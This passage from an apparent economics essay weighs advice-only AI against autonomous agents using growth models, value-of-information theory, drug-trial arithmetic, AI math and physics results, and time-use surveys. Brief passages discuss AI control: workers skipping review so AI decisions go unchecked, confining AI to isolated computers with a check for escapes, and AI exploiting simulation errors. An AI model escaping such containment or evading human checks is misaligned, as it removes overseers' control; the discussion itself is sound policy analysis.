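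Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times from 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges. Average growth was 1.8% a year without AI, 2.0% with tools and 5.8% with agents. By 2045, output with agents averaged 3.55 times output with tools. Compared with the economy without AI, tools had raised output by 3% and agents by 268%, so s was about 1%.

A few runs with explosive growth account for much of that average. Median annual growth was 2.0% with tools and 4.6% with agents. At those rates, the agent economy would be about 1.65 times as large as the tool economy after 20 years. In 2% of the runs, the tool economy came out slightly ahead because agents were too few and not productive enough.

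Some of the gap is also built into the model. Sytsma acknowledges that faster growth with agents is unsurprising, because the model defines growth in the Tool World as limited by human population growth. The two worlds also have different AI. Sytsma based the range for tools on studies in which existing AI raised productivity by 14% to 60%, and describes the Tool World's systems as narrow and specialized. The agents are hypothetical systems at least as good as people at everything. An AI that can do the work of up to 20 researchers would probably be worth more than nine-tenths of one researcher even if it only gave advice. Measuring s would require the same AI in both worlds.

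One of Sytsma's other choices probably understates what agents could do. The model's results depend most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can support. Sytsma assumes that each agent needs between 100 and 100,000 petaFLOP-days, where one petaFLOP-day is the work of a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. But the estimate of the human brain's computing power that Sytsma cites implies that an agent working human hours would need only about a quarter of a petaFLOP-day each day. However, Sytsma also counts robot bodies as part of agent labor but makes the number of agents depend only on computers, so physical work costs too little in the model.

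The large gains in growth came in the runs where agents made up more than 90% of the research workforce. Where they made up less than a quarter, growth was only marginally faster than with tools. An economy that lets AI act only in a few approved areas might therefore end up much closer to the Tool World than to the Agent World.

The gap also looks smaller if output before 2045 counts as well as output in that year. Sytsma added up output over the whole period, discounting later years at 8%. On that measure, the tool economy would need 10% to 23% more output to be as valuable as the agent economy, depending on how risk-averse the person choosing is. The agents' advantage comes mostly near the end of the period and would presumably keep growing afterwards.

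### Giving researchers a better adviser

The equation for technology can show how much depends on capping a tool's contribution at nine-tenths of a researcher. Suppose that the number of human researchers stays fixed and that advice multiplies their output by k from 2025 onward. If A starts at 1, then 20 years later

A = (1 + 0.55 × 0.009 × 20 × k)^(1/0.55).

Without AI, k is 1 and A reaches 1.19. With Sytsma's best tool, k is 1.9 and A reaches 1.37, which is 1.15 times its level without AI. With k = 10, A reaches 3.49, or 2.9 times its level without AI. Once investment has caught up with the new technology, output rises in the same proportion as A.

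This calculation is rough because it assumes that every researcher gets the full benefit at once and that capital has fully adjusted by 2045. If the capital stock were no larger than it would have been without AI, the tenfold boost would multiply output by about 2.0 instead of 2.9. That is still more than the agents achieve at the median growth rate, where output is about 1.7 times as high as without AI. The comparison favors advice, since an AI able to make researchers ten times as productive would presumably be a better agent than most of those in Sytsma's runs. But it shows that the 1% figure for s reflects weak tools as much as the lack of permission to act.

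The result also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti, who cite the same earlier study of research productivity as Sytsma, use an exponent of −2 in a similar equation. Putting that number into Sytsma's equation reduces the gains considerably:

| Boost to researchers' output | Gain in 2045 output, exponent 0.45 | Gain in 2045 output, exponent −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 1.15 times | 1.10 times |
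| 10 times | 2.9 times | 1.6 times |

A harsher exponent also reduces what AI researchers can add, so it doesn't necessarily lower s.

It is unclear whether advice could ever make researchers ten times as productive. By Amdahl's law, it would have to replace at least 90% of the time that research takes, even if the advice were instant and needed no checking. If a third of research time goes on execution, such as running experiments and building equipment, advice could make researchers at most three times as productive, and output in 2045 would be about 1.35 times as high with the exponent of 0.45. Advice could exceed that limit only by making some of the execution unnecessary, for example by helping researchers choose experiments better so that they need fewer. In laboratory science, the same limit would apply to agents that work only on computers, because they would also have to wait for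 experiments.

### Weak links across the economy

Sytsma's agents can replace people in every task. Jones and Tonetti instead start from the concern that tasks people still perform will hold back the rest. They first look at how much past growth came from automating tasks, using ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate when each task was automated. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

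Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but firms had never given them any new tasks. In their March 2026 draft, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) would have disappeared. As machines get better at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks become cheap and take up a smaller share of spending, so further improvements matter less. Computers, for example, have become far more powerful, but the share of business income that pays for them has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

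A rule against AI action would stop only some automation, so 87% is much too high an estimate of the loss it would cause. Critics could argue that advice-only AI would be a similar freeze, because an economy might have better and better advice and spend less and less on it while people did everything else at the old speed. But when an AI takes over comparing suppliers from a manager, a machine has taken on a new task, even if the manager still places the order. Firms could also keep buying conveyor belts and ordinary payroll software, perhaps with designs that AI had improved.

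The figure is uncertain even as an estimate of the past. It falls to 57% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.1 instead of 0.3, and rises above 100% if it is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti report no figure for the case in which automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk they gave in February 2026, Balsinde puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half.

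Weak links also limit what agents can add. Jones and Tonetti suppose that machines become infinitely productive at everything a remote worker could do on a computer, which they take to be a third of the economy. With an elasticity of 0.3, total output rises by only 18%, because the other two-thirds of the economy is unchanged. That third includes actions such as sending messages and placing orders, so the 18% is closer to the value of perfect agents without robots than to the value of perfect advice.

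If analysis makes up half of this remote work, then by the same formula perfect advice would raise output by about 8%, so s would be a little under one half. These figures assume the people whose work disappears do nothing else. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks, perfect advice would raise output by about 25% and perfect agents by about 48%, so s would be just over one half. In both cases s is far higher than in Sytsma's model, mainly because agents without robots achieve much less.

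Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. If machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole, income in 2060 is only 13% above its previous trend. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

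For each pace, they compare a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which 3% of tasks always need a person. At the private-business pace, the two futures are indistinguishable for about 75 years. Eventually, growth becomes explosive in the first, while in the second it falls toward the rate at which people improve, assumed to be 0.5% a year.

A permanent rule against AI action resembles the second future, but it would probably leave people with far more than 3% of tasks. Suppose it left them with 10%, down from 19% in 2023. If machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, as they have across private business, the economy would reach that limit in about 38 years. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, it would take about 15. Automation speeds up in the simulations, so the economy would reach the limit sooner. Until then, the rule might have little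 economic effect, provided advice and ordinary machines automated other tasks as quickly as agents would have. After that, s would fall toward zero.

These simulations don't establish how soon the limit would matter, because their numbers have changed between drafts and critics dispute the model's structure. In slides from February 2026, Jones put income 4% above trend by 2040 at the slower pace. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that little in the model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve all kinds of work together, whereas companies have a strong incentive to aim research at whichever task is holding them back. Coey adds that AI might change how research works, and that the model can't represent AI improving itself because it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas.

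Coey suggests adding a stock of "digital workers" that grows with investment. This would bring the model closer to Sytsma's and make agents more valuable compared with advice. Coey also suggests letting people and machines perform a task together, which would make advice more valuable. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine does each task, and a better computer never makes a person better at a task the person still does. Their model therefore does not directly represent an electrician who finds a fault faster with AI advice.

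This omission could matter as much as the automation of remote work. Labor receives about two-thirds of all income, so with the same elasticity of 0.3, making people a third more productive at all their tasks would raise output by 18%, as much as making every remote worker's task infinitely productive. Advice that slightly improves the work of nurses, builders and drivers could be worth more than perfect analysis in offices. Experiments are needed to find out whether advice can improve that kind of work by a third.

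Robots are the main threat to this argument. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to a later version of Jones and Tonetti's work, predicts that robots will do general physical labor as well as a typical person by around 2030, and that the economy will grow by at least 30% a year by 2040. The fastest case in that later version reaches 13%. Bayesian Investor argues that once robots can do the remaining human tasks, the elasticity of substitution hardly matters, because shortages of energy and other inputs, rather than of people, will limit growth. The forecast relies heavily on rapid progress in computer-based tasks carrying over to physical ones. If it is right, people would be a weak link only where law or custom required them, and a rule against AI action would cost the economy far more than in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation.

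### When AI directs human workers

Until robots are good enough to do physical work, AI could direct people to do it. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought, a research nonprofit, describe this as the first stage of very rapid industrial growth. They argue that workers directed by AI could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. If so, human execution would limit the value of advice much less than critics expect.

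A larger physical workforce could supply part of that increase. Ide and Talamàs cite a figure of more than 100 million Americans in jobs that depend mainly on knowledge, out of roughly 160 million workers. If AI took over all the thinking in those jobs and everyone in them moved to physical work, the physical workforce would become about 2.7 times as large. Each worker would then have to produce almost four times as much for output to rise tenfold.

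These workers would also need tools, vehicles and buildings. In Sytsma's production formula, 2.7 times as many workers with the same capital produce only 1.9 times as much. Output per worker would have to rise more than fivefold on top of that, or investment would have to grow very quickly. AI could help by keeping equipment running day and night, preventing mistakes and teaching newcomers as they work. But a bricklayer with perfect instructions still has to lift the bricks, and nobody has yet tested across an economy how much faster such instructions would make ordinary physical work.

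In the next stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. Output from robots could then keep multiplying, whereas directing people would raise output only once, even if the gain were tenfold. For an economy that never allowed AI to act, s could be high during the first stage and collapse during the second.

Under AI direction, a system that tells millions of people what to do each minute still counts as advice-only because it produces only information, but it makes the decisions and people only carry them out. The safety case for advice-only AI relied on people judging the advice before acting on it. If an instruction takes one minute to carry out and half a minute to judge, judging every instruction cuts output by a third. Workers who skip that step to save time carry out the AI's decisions unchecked, as a robot arm controlled by an AI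 agent would.

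## Decision theory: when better information is worth more than faster action

Models like Ide and Talamàs's count how many jobs people and machines complete, but leave out the gain from choosing better jobs. Defenders of advice-only AI think most of the value of advice comes from that gain. Their best argument comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, in which the value of information depends on the choices it improves, not the hours it saves.

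### The value of information

Ronald Howard of Stanford University invented the standard measure in 1966, according to *The Value of Information in War*, a short introduction to the idea. The value of information is the expected payoff from choosing after learning something, minus the expected payoff from choosing without it:

VOI = E[max E(payoff | what you learn)] − max E(payoff).

Each maximum picks the best of the available choices, and the outer E averages over everything the person might learn.

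The same introduction gives an example in which a day has a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit. Going without an umbrella therefore costs $50 on average. If an umbrella costs $20, the best choice without a forecast is to buy one. With a perfect forecast, the suit's owner buys an umbrella only when it will rain, which costs $2 on average, so the forecast is worth $18.

If the suit cost $5,000 and the umbrella $200, the forecast would be worth $180, although reading it would take the same few seconds. Multiplying every payoff in a decision by ten multiplies the value of information by ten. Raising only the potential loss does not always increase that value. With a more expensive suit and the same $20 umbrella, the forecast would still be worth $18, because the owner would buy the umbrella anyway.

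Hours of work enter the formula only as part of the cost of a choice. An analyst might take two days to compare two sites for a £50 million warehouse, and the same time to compare two office leases worth £50,000. An AI that makes either comparison saves two days' wages, but a better answer is worth a thousand times as much for the warehouse if the payoffs are a thousand times as large.

Critics can reply that big decisions are rare and that people already pay for good advice on them. The firm building the warehouse has probably hired consultants, so the AI is worth only as much as it improves on their advice. Defenders therefore need a field where the stakes are high and experts still usually choose wrong. Drug development fits, since only about one in ten drug programmes that enter human trials wins approval.

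### A $100 million trial

Suppose a clinical trial costs $100 million and has a 10% chance of producing a drug worth $2 billion. The expected profit is $200 million minus the $100 million cost, or $100 million. Advice could raise the chance of success, and faster or cheaper execution could lower the cost.

| Change | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| None | $100 million |
| Advice doubles the chance of success | $300 million |
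| The trial costs half as much | $150 million |
| The company runs two half-price trials | $300 million |
| Advice doubles the chance, and the company runs two half-price trials | $700 million |

Halving the cost of a trial is a good substitute for advice only if the company spends the savings on a second trial. With a fixed budget, the expected number of successes is proportional to p/c, where p is the chance of success and c is the cost of a trial. Doubling p has the same effect as halving c, so a company can trade advice against throughput. This assumes that it has a second drug as promising as the first. If the two drugs treat the same disease and only one of them can earn the $2 billion, the two trials are worth $280 million.

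The last row of the table, where advice and throughput are complements, is less helpful to defenders. In that row, an agent gives the same advice and also halves the cost of trials. If the company has many drugs to test, the agent adds $600 million and advice alone adds $200 million, so s, the share of the possible gain that advice captures, is one-third. If the company has only one drug worth testing, the agent raises profit to $350 million and s is 80%.

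Advice can improve the odds only by changing which drug the company tests, or how, because it can't change what a drug does in the body. If the company has a single drug, even a perfect adviser can only tell it whether to go ahead. The company would then run the trial in the 10% of cases where it would succeed and save $100 million in the other 90%. The advice is worth $90 million because it raises expected profit from $100 million to $190 million.

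Now suppose the company has 100 untested drugs, ten of which would work. A perfect adviser picks one of those ten, the trial succeeds, and the profit is $1.9 billion. The advice is now worth $1.8 billion, or 20 times as much, because the company can spend its money on a better drug.

If attempts succeed with probability p, even perfect advice can multiply the number of successes from the same number of attempts by at most 1/p. That limit is a factor of ten for drugs with a 10% chance of success, but only about 1.05 for a task that people already get right 95% of the time. Advice could still direct people to more valuable successes, but if it only improves the odds, it is most likely to beat higher throughput in work where most attempts fail.

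### Predicting better or screening more

Before testing a drug in people, companies screen candidates with cheaper chemical, cell and animal tests. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, asked how much the accuracy of these tests matters compared with their number.

In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let one chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. Yet from 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. Researchers call this trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips), with "Moore" spelled backward.

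In Scannell and Bosley's model, each candidate has a score on an early test, Y, and a true score in patients, R. Both scores follow bell curves, and the correlation between them, ρ, measures how well the test predicts the result in patients. The company picks candidates whose test score is above a threshold y, and a candidate is a success if its true score is above a threshold r. The share of picks that succeed is

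P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y).

A company can set a higher threshold if it screens 10,000 candidates for each one it picks than if it screens 100.

Scannell and Bosley found that over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 improves the success rate more than screening ten times as many candidates. The gain can be larger than that. If 1% of all candidates would work, their formula gives these results:

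| Correlation between test and patients | Candidates screened per pick | Chance that the pick works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 100,000 | 28% |
| 0.4 | 1,000,000 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 35% |

In this case, a gain of 0.1 in correlation is worth as much as a hundredfold increase in screening. Extra screening adds little when the test is very poor. At a correlation of 0.1, screening 100 times as many candidates raises the chance only from 2.6% to 3.3%. Extra screening helps more when the test is good and working drugs are very rare.

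Adding more poor tests doesn't make up for lacking a good one either. In another calculation, Scannell and Bosley assumed that one candidate in ten was good and that each test passed one in ten. With a single test at a correlation of 0.9, a company screens 14 candidates for each good one it finds. With two tests at 0.7 it screens 33, and with three at 0.6, 70.

The history of drug discovery counts against critics of advice-only AI, because machines made much of the physical work far faster and the output of drugs per dollar still fell. *Badapple*, a paper on misleading results in drug screening, likewise describes a consensus that more throughput alone is not enough. Scannell and Bosley suspect that researchers used up the most accurate disease models, since an accurate model tends to lead to a cure, after which research moves on to diseases with poor models. Their calculations show that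 a small loss of accuracy could cancel enormous gains in speed, but they don't establish that this happened.

It's harder to say whether an AI adviser could supply the missing 0.1. Nobody can test a large number of candidates in several disease models and then in people, so researchers can't measure the correlation precisely. Scannell and Bosley call estimates of it educated guesses at best. A company that bought better advice might not be able to tell for years that it was better.

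The most accurate information has also tended to come from acting. In what Scannell and Bosley call the golden age of drug discovery, researchers often tried drugs directly on patients. They tested few drugs, but a patient's response predicts other patients' responses very well. Scannell and Bosley's result is therefore a stronger argument against faster laboratory screening than against faster trials in people, which test one idea and produce the data for choosing the next.

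### Genetic evidence as a form of advice

Some advice about drugs is already easy to look up. Most drugs act on a particular protein, called the target, and genetic studies can show whether people with an unusual version of the gene for that protein are more or less likely to have a disease. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) estimated how well this information predicts a drug's clinical success.

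One study compared 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease, taken from a commercial database of drug programmes, with 81,939 known links between genes and traits. About 7% of the pairs had genetic support. Among pairs that reached human trials, those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to lead to a marketed drug. The ratio was 3.7 when the evidence came from a catalogue of single-gene disorders, and above two in 11 of 17 areas of medicine.

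If 10% of programmes succeed and 7% of them have genetic support, a ratio of 2.6 implies success rates of about 23% with support and 9% without. At 23%, the $100 million trial has an expected profit of $360 million, instead of $100 million at 10%. A company that ignored the genetic evidence would succeed 10% of the time, so it would need about 2.3 times as many trials to get the same number of drugs.

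A review of genetic methods, *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*, attributes about half of drug failures to lack of efficacy and a quarter to lack of safety. In most of these cases, the company chose the wrong drug to test, so a faster or more careful trial would have reached the same result.

The ratio of 2.6 may overstate what a company would gain by following the genetic evidence from the start. In most cases, researchers discovered the genetic support only after the drug programme had begun. This timing rules out the possibility that companies put extra effort into those drugs because of the evidence. But *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* pointed out that earlier estimates of this kind leave the benefit of choosing targets this way in advance unclear. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with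 genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, had found some evidence that the pattern holds when the genetic evidence comes first, though only for single-gene disorders. They estimated that genetic support more than doubles the chance of approval when the responsible gene is clear.

Independent checking of the 2.6 figure has been slow. *ct-validation*, a paper from October 2026, notes that other researchers have trouble reproducing it because it depends on proprietary data, and offers free software for repeating the analysis with public data.

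The figure also applies only to drugs that companies already thought worth testing. Genetic evidence is a much weaker guide on its own. When large studies raised the number of genes linked to type 2 diabetes from 217 to 862, only two of the 645 new genes were targets of drugs already on the market. Advice that works well as a final check on a shortlist may therefore be of little help in deciding what to put on it.

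### Work whose product is an answer

In drug development, somebody has to run the trial after the adviser has finished, but in some other work the answer is the whole product. Mathematics is the clearest case, because a result can be true without anyone placing an order or running a laboratory. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A Chinese news report, *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* (Yang, 2026), adds that the model proved the conjecture in every dimension, using a new auxiliary equation, and that OpenAI had a version in the proof-checking language Lean a day later. The result also settles two other central problems of analysis, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture.

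In physics, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working in the company's coding tool Codex, got 49 right for a total of $116, or $2.33 each. It seemed at first to have made several more mistakes, but the experts found that those errors were in their own solutions.

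Whether advice-only AI could have produced these answers depends on how the systems worked. In the physics test, every system could write and run its own programs, which makes it an agent. Some of the problems clearly call for this, such as one that asks for a simulation of fluid flowing over a flat plate. Chandra and colleagues also tested the systems on isolated computers without web search, where Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems, but they did not test a system that could not run programs.

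Such a system could write each program and have a physicist run it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the physicist earns $60 an hour and would need eight hours to solve a problem alone, which costs $480. If the AI needs ten programs run and each takes five minutes of the physicist's time, the answer costs about $52. The agent's answer costs a little over $2, so advice saves 90% as much as the agent does. If the AI needs 100 programs run, the work takes the physicist more than eight hours and the advice saves nothing. Either way, the physicist can handle only a limited number of problems a day, while a laboratory could run hundreds of agents at once.

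Most of this loss would disappear if a ban on AI action made an exception for calculation on an isolated computer. An AI confined there can't place orders or send messages, and an automated review of the physics runs found no case of a system escaping. A strict definition of advice-only AI rules out running code, but the reasons for wanting advice-only AI apply less strongly to an AI that can only calculate on an isolated computer than to one with an email account.

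For mathematics the evidence is more mixed, because readers can't tell from a finished proof how the model found it. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI did not disclose whether its model wrote each proof in an earlier set in one attempt or revised it repeatedly using Lean. If the model did revise its proofs this way, a ban on running code would interrupt the work at every revision. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) was still criticizing the lack of transparency in November.

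A system with many agents is still advice-only AI if the agents only exchange ideas and nothing but a proof leaves the system. Some famous mathematical results used many agents. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For another proof, described in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (2026), the model was prompted to divide the work among as many as 64 agents.

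Other results needed much less. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, very roughly $100 to $1,000, which is too little to have used thousands of agents. According to a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, two public models proved another major result in their ordinary chat interfaces, though chat services can also run code.

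The clearest example of a model reasoning without tools comes from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Scientific American reported that an experimental OpenAI system solved five of the six problems without internet access or mathematical software. Although these problems are easier than research problems, the result shows that a model can write correct, difficult proofs by reasoning alone. This ability seems likely to extend to at least some research problems, but no published test has compared the same model with and without tools on them.

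A finished proof may still be far from having economic value. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the results released on October 6. He expected some to have practical value eventually, once people understood the new ideas and could apply them elsewhere. OpenAI described its later proofs as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups to study them.

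Human understanding is therefore a bottleneck for these answers, but it is separate from execution, and better advice can relieve it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen found the central idea of one AI proof buried in the paper and wrote that he gained no understanding from the Lean version. He wished OpenAI had used a couple more prompts on the explanation, which an advice-only system could have written.

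Theoretical physicists also have to decide which calculations are worth doing. Chandra and colleagues noted that a well-defined calculation comes late in research, after someone has built a theory and found a good question about it. In their experience, AI systems asked for new problems tend to concentrate on details that people find uninteresting. An agent would have this weakness as much as an adviser, since being allowed to act wouldn't fix it.

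### Advice that changes nothing, and ideas that have to wait

Accurate information is worth nothing if it can't change a choice. The $100 million trial breaks even at a 5% chance of success because a successful drug is worth $2 billion. Suppose an AI can tell the company whether its drug's chance is 6% or 14%, each equally likely. The company will run the trial in both cases, so the information has no value. If the company could instead test an otherwise identical drug with a 10% chance, it would switch whenever the answer was 6%. Switching would raise the expected payoff by $80 million half the time, making the information worth $40 million.

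People may also ignore good advice even when they are free to follow it, which experiments can test. But even a company that wants to follow the advice may have to wait for a laboratory to test it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that as AI makes scientific ideas almost free, the shortage moves to the money, equipment and people needed to test them. Materials scientists can already predict millions of new crystal structures by computer, but someone has to make and measure each material to check the prediction.

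Suppose a laboratory can test 100 ideas a year and 5% of ideas are good. Without advice, it finds five good ones a year. An AI then proposes 10,000 ideas of the same average quality and ranks them, with a correlation of 0.5 between its ranking and their actual quality. Scannell and Bosley's formula implies that the 100 highest-ranked ideas include about 36 good ones, so the laboratory finds about seven times as many good ideas without testing any faster. Tomašev and colleagues similarly predict that better ways of ranking ideas before costly tests will be very valuable.

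If the AI proposes 100,000 ideas instead, the best 100 contain about 52 good ones. Beyond that the gains must shrink, because the laboratory can't find more than 100 good ideas in 100 tests. The AI also makes extra laboratory space more valuable. A second laboratory would find about 26 more good ideas a year with 10,000 ranked ideas to draw on, compared with five more without the AI.

This shortage of tests limits agents as well as advice. A software agent can order supplies, schedule equipment and handle paperwork, but it can't grow cells or give a patient a dose. Tomašev and colleagues list patient recruitment, administrative staff and monitoring among the reasons trials have become more expensive. Agents could take over part of that work. If agents cut the cost of a trial from $100 million to $70 million, the company in the earlier example could run 43% more trials. With the advice that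 doubles the chance of success, its expected profit would be $471 million, compared with $300 million from advice alone, and s would be 54%. Robots that could do laboratory work would lower s further.

Simulations can replace some physical tests, but they simplify the world, and an AI searching for a good result may find one that exists only because of an error in the simulation. Existing medical records can suggest causes but not establish them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore treat both as ways to filter ideas before testing, and expect fields that can check their results by computer to advance faster than other fields.

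The wait for a test can be long. Minikel and colleagues estimate that drug companies have tried only 1.1% of the gene-disease pairings that genetic evidence supports. In programmes that started from such evidence, the first trial came an average of 13 years after the genetic discovery, and approval came 21 years after it. Much of the evidence is recent, and chemists don't know how to make drugs that act on many of the proteins involved. An AI that could design such drugs would shorten part of the delay by advice alone.

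Trials in people would still take years and need volunteers, whose number AI can't easily increase. Trouble recruiting patients already delays many trials and ends some early. Better advice could make recruitment harder. If AI finds treatments that suit ever smaller groups of patients, each trial will have to recruit from fewer people and will take longer to produce a statistically reliable answer.

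## Records of working time: how much skilled work is execution

The accounting-software example used illustrative numbers, with analysis taking 60 of the employee's 100 hours. Researchers have measured how people in several well-paid occupations actually spend their time. They record activities such as meetings, coding and paperwork, so we have to sort these activities afterwards to estimate how much of a job is judgment, and the estimate can more than double depending on how we sort them.

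### Chief executives

Porter and Nohria (2018), in *How CEOs Manage Time*, analyzed the diaries of 27 chief executives, whose companies had average annual revenue of $13.1 billion. For 13 weeks, each executive's assistant coded the executive's time in 15-minute blocks and regularly checked the coding with the executive. The executives worked an average of 62.5 hours a week and spent 72% of that time in meetings.

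The diaries also show what the time was for (World Economic Forum, 2018). Strategy (21%), operating plans (4%) and mergers and acquisitions (4%) are the closest to judgment. People and relationships (25%), organization and culture (16%) and professional development (3%) mostly involve dealing with people. Reviews of business units (25%) and crises (1%) could be either. In a review, the executive may be working out why a division is losing money, or pressing its head to carry out a plan they have already agreed. The strategy hours may not all count as judgment, because they include explaining the strategy to other people.

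No category is execution by hand, because chief executives carry out their decisions through others. A company can have thousands of employees and still be short of people who can carry out a difficult decision well. Looking back, these executives most regretted not setting high enough standards in choosing the people who reported to them, and cleaning up after weak ones took valuable time. These regrets count against the defenders' picture of a workplace with plenty of people to do the work, even though the executives' reliance on others seems to fit it.

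A larger study, *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, 2020), found a similar pattern. It used one-week diaries for 1,114 heads of manufacturing firms in six countries, collected through daily phone calls to the executive or an assistant. On average, the executives spent 70% of their time interacting with others and 30% on supporting activities such as travel and preparation.

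### Physicians

*Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Sinsky et al., 2016) draws on 430 hours of observation of 57 US physicians in four specialties. During office hours, the physicians spent 27% of their time face to face with patients and 49% on electronic records and other desk work. Twenty-one of them also kept after-hours diaries and reported another one to two hours of work a night, mostly on records.

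Observers' records are more reliable than physicians' memories, but observers can't see when a physician is thinking. Time with a patient includes both diagnosis and reassurance. Desk work includes reading test results, which is judgment, ordering a scan, which is execution, and writing notes, which an advice-only system could draft. The physician might reach the diagnosis during any of these.

### Software developers

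In *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues asked Microsoft developers how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities in the past week. The 484 who replied, 8% of those invited, reported spending about 12% of their time on meetings and communication, 11% on coding, 9% on debugging, 6% on designing systems and 5% on reviewing code. They spent the rest on 11 other activities, such as writing tests, setting up software and answering support tickets. The survey took place in mid-2024, before coding agents were common. Microsoft was running a security campaign at the time, which may have changed how developers spent that week.

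Design is judgment, and code review is mostly checking. Debugging takes judgment to work out what is wrong, but it also involves running the program repeatedly, which advice-only AI can't do. Advice-only AI can still write code for the developer to run, even though coding looks like execution.

The share of time spent coding also depends heavily on how coding is defined. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) reviews surveys of developers and reports that active coding takes 11% to 16% of the week in surveys that list activities in detail. The share is above 60% when "coding" also includes related work such as debugging.

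### Research scientists

The best recent data come from an official Norwegian survey of academic staff with 11,045 usable responses, reported in *Ingen uke er gjennomsnittlig* ("No week is average") (Gunnes and Wendt, 2025). Professors spent 29% of their time on research and 8% applying for research money. Doctoral research fellows spent 68% on research. In the United States, 4,175 professors surveyed for *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) reported spending 39% of their time on research and 9% on fundraising.

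The difference between professors and fellows suggests that universities already divide the work much as the specialist and clerk did in the software example. Once a scientist leads a group, the team often does all the practical work, according to Chemistry World. But doctoral fellows are trained scientists, and a professor needs funding before adding another.

These surveys record research as a single activity, so they don't separate time spent thinking about an experiment from time spent running it. Pearson Lab's *Time allocation in neuroscience research* (2016) divides research into stages, but it is an informal poll of about 95 neuroscientists. The median respondent spent 26% of a project on data analysis and 24% on data collection. The other categories were experimental design, piloting, writing up and peer review.

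Respondents who gave a larger share of the project to design gave smaller shares to collecting and analyzing data, with a correlation of −0.38 in each case. Pearson Lab suggests that careful design may save work later, as it did for the scientist with 16 theories to test. The evidence for this is slight, because six shares that must add up to 100% would show correlations of around −0.2 even if design saved nothing.

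### From hours to ceilings

If advice removes a share p of the working time, Amdahl's law limits the gain in output per hour to a factor of 1/(1 − p). The table applies this limit to each occupation twice, first counting only a narrow set of activities as replaceable and then a broad one. The calculation assumes the advice is instant and nobody spends time checking it.

| Work | Narrow sorting | Ceiling | Broad sorting | Ceiling |
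|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 29%: strategy, plans, mergers | 1.4 times | 55%: also reviews and crises | 2.2 times |
| Physicians | 25%: half of desk work | 1.3 times | 49%: all desk work | 2.0 times |
| Software developers | 11%: design, code review | 1.1 times | 31%: also coding and debugging | 1.4 times |
| Norwegian professors | 8%: funding applications | 1.1 times | 37%: also all research | 1.6 times |
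| Neuroscience projects | 26%: data analysis | 1.4 times | 76%: all but data collection | 4.2 times |

The narrow figure for physicians is a guess, since the published categories don't separate reading and drafting from the rest of desk work. The broad figure for neuroscience is certainly too high, because it counts piloting, which is laboratory work. As a rough check on the figure for chief executives, if advice could replace only the time they spend alone (28% in Porter and Nohria's diaries), the ceiling would again be 1.4.

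Most of these ceilings are low, as critics would expect, but agents have ceilings too. An agent that works only on a computer can't examine a patient, record from a brain or attend a chief executive's one-to-one meetings. If the broad sorting is right, advice can already save most of the time such an agent could save in those jobs. Email is an exception. Electronic communication took 24% of the chief executives' time, and an advice-only system could draft their messages but not send them.

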